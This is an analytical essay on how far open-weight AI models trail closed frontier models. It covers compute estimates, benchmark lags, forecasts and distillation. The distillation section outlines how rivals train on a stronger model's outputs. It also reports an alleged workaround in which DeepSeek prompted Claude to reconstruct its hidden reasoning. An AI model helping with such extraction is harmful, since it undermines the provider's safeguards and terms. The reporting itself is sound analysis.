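With *r* = 10 and *k* = 3, the compute lag is 25 months. With *g* = 6, the capability lag is under ten months, because effective compute grows 18-fold a year and ten times as much is only a few months' growth. (From GPT-4 to GPT-5 training compute grew about 1.6-fold a year, and from GPT-4 to Grok 4 about fourfold, so three is a middling assumption.)

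Ten months is still longer than the six-month lag that Epoch AI found on the ECI in early 2026 with its strict rule. A six-month lag would mean the effective gap was only about fourfold. Either open-weight developers get two or three times as much out of each operation as closed developers, for instance by training on the outputs of closed models, or some of the assumed numbers are wrong. It's hard to tell which, because the growth rates are rough and the tenfold ratio is based on guesses.

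### How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose lead author is also Ho. At that rate, the compute needed halves about every four and a half months. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

Single comparisons show how uncertain any such rate is. DeepSeek-V2 came out 420 days after GPT-4 and had nearly the same ECI score with a twentieth of the compute. That implies the compute needed for that score fell 14-fold per year, but the uncertainty interval for GPT-4 alone allows anything from sixfold to 26-fold. Other pairs in Epoch AI's table give implausible results. DeepSeek-R1-0528 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet only three months later with an eighth of the compute, which would imply a fall of several thousandfold per year. Gpt-oss-120b came out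 after R1-0528, used more compute and scored lower, which would mean that methods got worse.

Developers differ in efficiency at any one time. If a less efficient developer reaches a level of capability first and a more efficient one reaches it next, the difference between them looks like progress. Averaging over many models smooths this out, but the result still depends on which models are included. Llama 3.1-405B and the Grok models affect it a lot because their developers used unusually large amounts of compute to reach their scores, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

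The definition also covers gains that have little to do with the initial training on text. Developers follow that stage, called pretraining, with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Counting only pretraining compute would attribute those ten points to better methods, although some came from compute used later.

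The rate may also have changed, since the sixfold estimate dates from 2025. METR calculates that OpenAI's pretraining results have improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. General capability scores haven't sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

How fast training methods improve affects how long catching up would take. If methods became six times as efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs, and no prospect of more, would have to wait 15 months for them to make up the difference. It would wait 25 months if the yearly gain were threefold, and between ten and eleven months if it were 14-fold.

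### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outsiders had generally assumed that the closed models of 2026 took well over 10²⁶ operations to train. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), a response to a similar release by OpenAI. Radar Digital reported that Kaplan also said Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records.

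Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that people often overestimate the company's training compute and that many of the models used much less than 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a later clarification that the limit includes reinforcement learning.

One outside estimate shows the size of the correction. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had guessed that training Claude Opus 4 and its successors took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov revised the assumptions, which cuts the estimate to about a quarter. Under the old guess, Claude Opus 4.6 would have used about 50 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, which came out nine days earlier. Under the new one, it used about 13 times as much, close to the ratio for GPT-5.

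Epoch AI's table needs less correction because it gives no figure for most Claude models. It lists 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That fits the account of the academic Ethan Mollick, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Anthropic told him the model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov notes that these could include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models. If they used more than 10²⁶, the gap at the top could still be large. The disclosure also covers only Anthropic. OpenAI and Google may train differently, and the estimate for Grok 4 is still 5 × 10²⁶.

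A smaller compute gap does not shorten the capability lag, which is measured from test results alone, but it does change the likely explanation. Kaplan says that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capability in recent years, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. If so, much of the closed developers' lead comes from knowing how to train, and open-weight developers could match many Claude models with runs they can probably afford once they know the methods. It is much harder to estimate how soon they would learn those methods than how soon they could rent the chips.

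The disclosure also shows that training compute is a poor legal test of capability. California and New York both set the threshold in their frontier AI laws at 10²⁶ operations, and most 2026 Claude models fall below it. Anthropic wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 would still fall below that.

### Kimi K3 and the other large open models of 2026

The training compute of open-weight models has become harder to estimate, perhaps because developers disclose less about it. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, is one of the last open-weight models with a compute figure in Epoch AI's May table. The table has no figure for GLM-5 or Kimi K2.6, and there seems to be no public estimate for Kimi K3.

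Kimi K3's size allows a crude guess at its training compute. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about one trillion. If Moonshot kept the same share of them active and used the same amount of data, training Kimi K3 took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If it increased the data in proportion to the parameters, training took about 4.5 × 10²⁵. Either assumption could be badly wrong. Moonshot may well have made a smaller share of the parameters active, which would reduce the compute needed, or used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, which these estimates leave out.

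If the range is right, Kimi K3 used roughly as much raw compute as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B, and two to six times less than Anthropic's 10²⁶. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶, a figure Nesov uses as an example, the gap would be 7 to 19 times. The training-compute gap in late 2026 could therefore be anywhere from about twofold to about twentyfold, and nobody outside the companies has the data to narrow that range.

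### Total compute

A company uses only some of its chips for a final training run and needs the rest for experiments, producing training data and serving customers. The gap in total compute is about tenfold or more, and Kaplan's disclosure does not reduce it. According to Ho, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI's advantage was larger still. Anthropic's spending rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

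Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding better methods takes experiments. AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, and Ho finds that this is also true of MiniMax and Zhipu AI. These two companies can't simply copy finished training recipes, or they would have little need to experiment.

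Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With equally good staff and a tenth of the research compute, a developer would improve its methods about 2.8 times more slowly. Up to the middle of 2026, open-weight models had not fallen much further behind, even though this difference alone should have widened the gap steadily. The most likely reason is that methods spread between companies. The 2.8 figure also depends on exponents that one modeller chose.

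In April, Ho tentatively guessed that the gap in total compute had not changed much over time, but said there was too little data. There are signs that it could widen. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI examined in late 2026 has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Some of the rest is for rent, so a government or a large company could close much of the gap by funding an open-weight developer, subject to export controls.

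### Models that fit on a consumer graphics card

The best open-weight models need one or more servers, so people must wait longer to run the same capability at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

The limit here is the card's memory, which has to hold all the weights. Compressed to four bits each, 35 billion weights take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. Whether a model fits depends very little on its training compute. By the formula above, a model with half the parameters and twice the data takes the same compute to train but half the memory to run. Developers have made heavy use of this. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, to about 20 times the ratio that makes the best use of training compute alone.

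Epoch AI has not published a newer consumer-hardware figure, but its May 2026 table allows a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which runs on a 35-billion-parameter model, was released on 25 February 2026 and scored 144.9 on the ECI. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level 315 days earlier, so the lag was at least ten months, in line with the 2025 finding. The score's uncertainty interval spans more than ten points. The score is also for the version Alibaba hosts, and a copy compressed to run on a home computer would probably do a little worse.

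Small models may also look better on tests than they are in use. Ho notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than the full-sized models on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. For those tasks, the wait is probably longer than ten months.

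## How the gap has changed since 2023

Open-weight models took 16 months to pass the original GPT-4 on the ECI. Since the summer of 2024, the best new ones have matched closed models that were one to ten months old, depending on the test. Researchers disagree about whether the lag has kept shrinking since the start of 2025. On one index, the lag fell from nearly 10 months to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Over roughly the same period, a study of 17 benchmarks found that the lag grew, while on an average of 18 tests it stayed flat.

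### From GPT-4 to Llama 3.1

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Meta's open-weight Llama 2-70B, trained with about a twenty-sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, followed on 18 July and was far weaker. In SemiAnalysis's comparison on four tests of that period, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Epoch AI measured Llama 2 at 25% on the four-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond, no better than guessing.

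It is hard to say how many months Llama 2 trailed the closed frontier. Today's indexes use hard tests on which every 2023 model scores close to zero, so small errors can change how those models rank. yaroslavvb left out one small open-weight model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above the stronger Llama 2-70B and Mixtral 8x7B.

Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B narrowed the gap in December 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released on 23 July 2024, came close to the frontier. Raschka puts it 71 days behind on the Progress Index, counting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, Llama scored 51%, slightly above GPT-4o's 49%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days before Llama, scored 56%.

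Western developers produced the best open-weight models until July 2024. In the LessWrong study *How far behind are open models?*, counting only Chinese open-weight models made the lag much longer before that date but barely changed it afterwards.

### DeepSeek's winter and the Chinese releases of 2025

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, seven weeks after Llama 3.1-405B came out. Epoch AI found that the full o1 beat Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best downloadable model on these tests, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 29 on a set of hard mathematics problems.

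DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, matched Claude 3 Opus on the Intelligence Index. Claude 3 Opus was 9.8 months old by then, which is the widest gap in yaroslavvb's series. Twenty-five days later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched the 130-day-old o1-preview on the Progress Index.

Open-weight models then improved more slowly. In July 2025 Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B that scored 145.8 on the ECI, at least 100 days after a closed model reached that level. In August, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had roughly caught up with DeepSeek on WeirdML but not surpassed it. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, scored slightly below Qwen3 on the ECI, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December scored less than a point above it. Meanwhile, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had advanced the closed frontier. By the time V3.2 came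 out, the ECI lag was about seven and a half months.

### The releases of 2026

The ECI lag changed a lot in the first months of 2026. It was 173 days when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April, just below the 150.0 that GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier. Thirteen days later Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and the lag at release was 153 days.

The measures differ most on DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April. It was 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index, the smallest gap in yaroslavvb's series, but eight months behind according to CAISI. The estimates for GLM-5.2 in June were closer, at 3.4 months on the index and about six according to CAISI.

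Kimi K3 followed in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that, until then, American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought the model was at least four months behind, and probably six. On the ECI, it was 144 days behind when its weights were released.

In the two months after Kimi K3, OpenAI and Anthropic each released new flagships, while Chinese developers released mostly small, fast models. One exception was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the Chinese commentator 佘 describes growing doubts about whether open-weight models could keep up.

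Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. According to 佘, Artificial Analysis estimated that releasing the weights would cut the gap between open-weight and closed models on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the scores as 55 for Kimi and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days later. By early December, the gap was back to 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes. Amazon's Ergo, which followed on 1 December, was about three months further behind the closed frontier than Kimi.

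### The measures side by side

The table gives each model's lag in months on the day its weights came out, except for GLM-5.3, where Epoch AI counted back from mid-October. A dash means there is no figure.

| Open-weight model | Intelligence Index | Progress Index | ECI, strict rule | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | at least 4.6 | 2.3 | – | GPQA Diamond: 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 9.8 | – | – | Time horizon, 15-minute mark: 6.2 |
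| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | – | 4.3 | – | Time horizon: 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | – | – | at least 3.3 | British cyber tests, January to September releases: 6–10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | – | – | – | Time horizon: 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | – | – | at least 7.5 | – |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | – | – | 5.7 | – |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | – | – | 5.0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 | – | – | US government tests: 8; British cyber tests: 5 to over 7 |
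| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 | – | – | US government tests: 6; British cyber tests: 4–7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 | – |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | – | – | – | Epoch AI's cyber index: 6–7 in mid-October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 1–2 | 2.1 | – | – |
| Ergo, December 2026 | – | 5.7 | – | – |

Three of the Intelligence Index figures follow from other facts. Llama 3.1-405B must have scored below DeepSeek-V3, because yaroslavvb includes only models that beat every earlier open-weight one. Claude 3 Opus, which scored at least as high as V3, was 141 days old when Llama came out. Kimi K3 ranked behind only two closed models, and the older of them, Fable 5, was 48 days old. Willison lists only one model above Kimi K3.1 Pro, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September.

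Some estimates of the gap cover a period rather than a single model. Epoch AI's daily average gap on the ECI was 4 months for early 2026, or 6 under its strict rule. In May, Ihle (2026) found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones.

### The case for narrowing and the case for widening

The best evidence that the gap has narrowed is in the Intelligence Index column, where the lag fell from 9.8 months at the end of 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in the first half of 2026. AISI found that the lag in cyberattack skills shrank less, from 6–10 months for models released in 2025 to 4–7 months for the two models it tested in 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that the general gap had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months, but it relies on external data rather than a new measurement.

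*How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks. CAISI's first estimate of the gap in months was eight, for V4 Pro. This seemed to support that finding, since Epoch AI had reported a much shorter gap of three months in October 2025. But CAISI and Epoch AI used different methods, and CAISI's second estimate, for GLM-5.2, was shorter.

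Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, a founder of the AI company Doubleword calculated the lag separately on 18 of Artificial Analysis' measures. On the coding index, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to only a month or two. On most of the others, the lag had grown moderately. The average stayed just under five months throughout. (The 18 include the Intelligence Index and three narrower indexes that combine results from other tests on the list, so this average counts some results twice.)

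A coding-heavy index will therefore show the gap narrowing. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The LessWrong study has more mathematics, science and puzzles. Haselhorst redrew the Intelligence Index lag chart with ECI scores and got a clearly different curve, without the sudden fall at the end.

The choice of test also affects which closed model is used to measure the gap. The Intelligence Index puts V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. On the ECI, Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Sonnet 4.6's level in November 2025. So even if V4 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 are exactly equal, V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind if the Intelligence Index is used to date when closed models reached that level, or 5.2 months behind if the ECI is used.

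Scoring old models on today's tests probably also exaggerates the narrowing. The Intelligence Index scores models from 2024 on tests such as Terminal-Bench, which few developers were training for at the time. On four tests from that period, SemiAnalysis found DeepSeek-V3 about level with GPT-4o, which was then seven and a half months old. If the gap started at seven and a half months, it has narrowed by about four months, to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, instead of by more than six.

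The start date matters just as much. The highest point in yaroslavvb's series is at DeepSeek-V3, and the lowest point in the LessWrong study is at R1, less than a month later. A trend is likely to go down if it starts from V3 and up if it starts from R1.

The lag was at its lowest when R1 came out, partly because closed reasoning models were still new. o1-preview was only 130 days old, so the lag could not have been longer than that on any score that only reasoning models could reach. A lag behind o1-preview could not have reached eight months before May 2025. Some of the widening after R1 may therefore reflect closed reasoning models having been around for longer.

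The two studies also average differently. yaroslavvb plots only the 23 releases that set an open-weight record, out of 324 open-weight models, and measures each on its release day. The LessWrong study counts every old gap that a new model closes, so a release that passes an old mark on a difficult private test can raise the study's average while lowering the lag on the Intelligence Index.

The Progress Index is better for comparing across years. By Raschka's figures on it, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind the frontier at release, R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. These figures cover only selected flagships, with none between R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, so they miss the slow period of 2025. Still, the best open-weight release of late 2026 was only a week closer to the frontier than the best one of mid-2024.

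### A forecast of no gap by December 2026

On 22 June 2026, Dborin extended a straight line through the lag on the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin cited the flat average lag across 18 measures as a reason to doubt the forecast.

On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. The forecast was also wrong on its own index, where the lag was between two and three months if Opus 5.5 was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score.

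The flat average did better. The daily lag on the Progress Index from late July to 3 December probably averaged a little over four months, as calculated earlier. The test is imperfect because the 18 measures differ from the Progress Index.

The straight line failed because the narrowing came mostly from coding. Once open-weight models were only a month or two behind in coding, that lag could not shrink much further, and the lag on most other tests was not falling. The line would also hold only if the release-day lag kept falling, but every open-weight developer needs some time to respond to a new closed model. In July, scaling01 fitted S-shaped curves to the same index and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, about a year later than Dborin's date. When scaling01 used ECI scores, the trend lines never crossed.

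### Judging each period by its own tests

SemiAnalysis divides the history of the gap into three periods: early scaling, reasoning and agents. It argues that each benchmark suits only the models of its day, so a single trend line is the wrong way to measure the gap. For each period, it chose a few tests that mattered at the time, weighted them equally and measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that started the period.

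By this method, open-weight models took about 17 months to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from its launch for developers in March 2023 until Llama 3.1-405B. The updated R1 of May 2025 caught up with o1-preview, the first reasoning model, after 8.5 months. Kimi K2.6 caught up with Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the agent period, after 4.8 months. SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time has halved with each period.

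The approach avoids scoring old models on tests nobody had thought of, which is a real problem with the Intelligence Index series. But the halving rests on only three cases, and other reasonable choices would change two of them:

- On the Progress Index, the original R1 had already matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. With that figure, the catch-up times are 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, and the last step is no longer a decrease.
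- GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' own agent tests. Open-weight models took six months to match it, until GLM-5.2.

Closed developers also released new models much more often. SemiAnalysis counts an average of 213 days between leading closed models in the first period, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. Open-weight developers took less time in each successive period to match the opening model, but closed developers still released about as many new leading models in that time.

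One objection to the halving is that closed developers may now spend longer on safety tests, which would make open-weight models look closer than they are. SemiAnalysis replies that such delays are not new. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, the delay before the public release of Fable 5 was only 114 days. Measuring the lag from the end of training would therefore add more to the lag behind GPT-4 than to the lag behind Fable 5.

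Tunguz (2026), an investor, sees a similar cycle on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Closed models led by a wide margin in 2023. After R1, open and closed models were close for nearly a year, and then GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 put closed models ahead again. Votes on chat answers are a poor guide to skill at long tasks, but this history helps explain why a trend measured over one or two years can show the gap either widening or narrowing.

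### What the disagreement leaves standing

The lag is shorter than it was in the year after GPT-4, and since then it has narrowed most clearly in coding. AISI also found that it narrowed in cyberattack skills, and that finding is fairly credible. The indexes of general ability show no common trend since early 2025. The ECI lag grew in the second half of 2025 and fell in 2026. By July 2026 it was still at least as long as a year earlier, unless a closed model had reached Qwen3-235B's level well before April 2025.

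The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Writing about Kimi K3, thezvi says the gap is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". The closed frontier rose about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and has risen about 15 a year since, so a six-month lag meant a difference of about four points in 2023 and more than seven in 2026.

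## How developers of open models keep up

The Chinese start-ups behind most of the best open-weight models have about a tenth of the computing power of the leading closed developers, but their models trail by only months. They invent methods that need less computing power, copy other people's, train on the outputs of stronger models (known as distillation), hire experienced researchers, and buy, rent or smuggle chips. In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI assessed most of these approaches and guessed that they shrink a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold without closing it. Evidence since then mostly fits that guess. Distillation is probably the biggest help, and American companies and officials spent much of 2026 trying to stop it.

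Ho judges a saving by whether it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If a new method halves everyone's training costs, a richer developer that had ten times as much compute as a poorer one still does.

### Inventing methods and copying them

DeepSeek has inventions of its own, including MLA, which cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A shortage of compute may encourage such work, since a developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

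But showing that an idea works at scale takes many experiments, and Ho notes that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. The Transformer (the design behind almost all language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. If anything, Ho expects developers with little compute to invent more slowly than their rivals.

A claim from November would count against this if it is true. Z.ai says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). GLM-5.4 would then be about three to four times smaller than models that perform equally well. However, Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 held up poorly on the US government's private test, and closed developers can also use the new design if Z.ai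 publishes it.

Copying is faster than inventing, partly because the follower knows it can be done. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release with only an outline of its design. Their version scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for the original, and may have used half the compute. Developers copied reasoning models even faster. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 130 days, and Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

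Even a developer that could copy a method instantly would lag, because it would still have to train a model. Ho uses three months as an example of training time. If R1 took that long to train, DeepSeek needed only about 40 days to work out the method.

In one economics paper that Ho cites, a 10% rise in research spending by other companies with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%. If the same relationship held for a tenfold rise in spending, market value would rise by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. This is at best a hint that copying alone can't make up a tenfold difference in compute, because the result is about market value, not compute.

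Closed developers also read open developers' papers and can take their models apart, so Ho doubts that open developers gain much more from copying than closed ones do. That seems a little too sceptical, because the lag has not grown steadily despite the gap in research compute. Open developers probably do get more from closed ones than the reverse, whether by copying methods or by distillation.

### Hiring people and getting chips

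Closed developers pay researchers more. According to Ho, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people take their knowledge to smaller developers, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction. Nathan Lambert thinks that Chinese and American developers have very similar access to talent (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects). Neither Ho nor Lambert estimates how much hiring helps developers, but on this evidence it doesn't favour open-weight ones.

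Unlike the other means, chips reduce the gap in compute itself. Ho's tenfold figure compares what companies spend on compute, so it should already include chips that Chinese developers rent legally, but it could miss smuggled ones. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) announces an April investigation that describes both legal and illegal routes. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite export controls, as The Decoder reported.

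The best indication of how much overseas chips matter comes from Moonshot. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. If compute sets the pace of releases, this suggests that Moonshot gets about half of its compute, or more, from abroad. In another case, The Business Times cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre.

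### How distillation works

In the original sense of the word, a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. Closed developers don't reveal those probabilities, so rivals use the finished text instead. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Collect prompts that exercise the desired skill, such as fixing a program with several software tools.
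2. Send them to the stronger model and save its answers, with its reasoning if possible.
3. Throw away wrong or badly written answers.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining text, token by token.
5. Let the student practise further with reinforcement learning.

Closed services usually hide the reasoning, which is the most valuable part of a model's output for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek worked around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

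The fourth step matters because reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the model succeeds at least once on only 1.6% of the tasks. If distillation first raises that chance to 10%, it succeeds at least once on more than 80% of them.

A developer can get started without a teacher model, though. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at the AI company Zyphra, points out that DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone. The method was less efficient and the results were a bit odd, but it worked. On this view, the scarce resources are varied practice tasks and reliable ways to score them, which developers have to build themselves.

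Anthropic's account partly answers this argument. Anthropic says that distillers also used Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks, and that DeepSeek used it to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, replies that the grading involved very few samples, that such grades are unreliable anyway, and that the strongest models cost too much to use this way. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a developer moves into a new field, such as research-level physics, and has no good examples of its own.

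### What DeepSeek-R1 taught smaller models

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, or about four billion tokens, to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Ho compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Model sizes are given as the number of parameters used per token.

| Model | Size | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
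|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH. On GPQA, R1 scored 46.5 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The largest student kept 80% of that margin, and the smallest kept only 19%. A small model can apparently learn a style of mathematical reasoning far more easily than it can store a lot of scientific knowledge.

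Ho estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Savings that vary this much reflect the tests more than general ability, and broader evidence suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests using a sixth as many tokens, though other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5's answers only about 56% of the time. Ho tentatively concludes from this evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of skills.

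### What Anthropic alleges

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers |
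| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning as an agent, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Alibaba's campaign lasted from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might make. The main signs of distillation are patterns across accounts, such as the same kind of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. Anthropic says it also matched technical data from the requests to particular companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved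 nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts, and it doesn't treat them as proof that distillation closed the gap. By its estimate, American models' lead over Chinese ones on the ECI fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. Most of the narrowing therefore came well before Alibaba's alleged campaign. Earlier distillation could have played a part, since OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models to build R1.

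Interconnects estimates that the exchanges in the February figures, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, total 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly MiniMax's. Olmo 3's whole set of examples for this stage of training had 20 billion, so the alleged amount could make a real difference. Lambert calls DeepSeek's share negligible, but at the same rate it is 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, nearly as much as the R1 output needed to train the Qwen models. The volume alone doesn't show whether the share is negligible, but Lambert is probably right, because part of DeepSeek's traffic was grading and politically sensitive questions.

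Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusation. SCSP notes that the company has denied a separate allegation about chips. In a commentary on the White House's position, Fudan University interprets the American campaign as an attempt to keep access to AI and the terms of competition in line with American interests.

### How much Chinese progress depends on it

In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. The report says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

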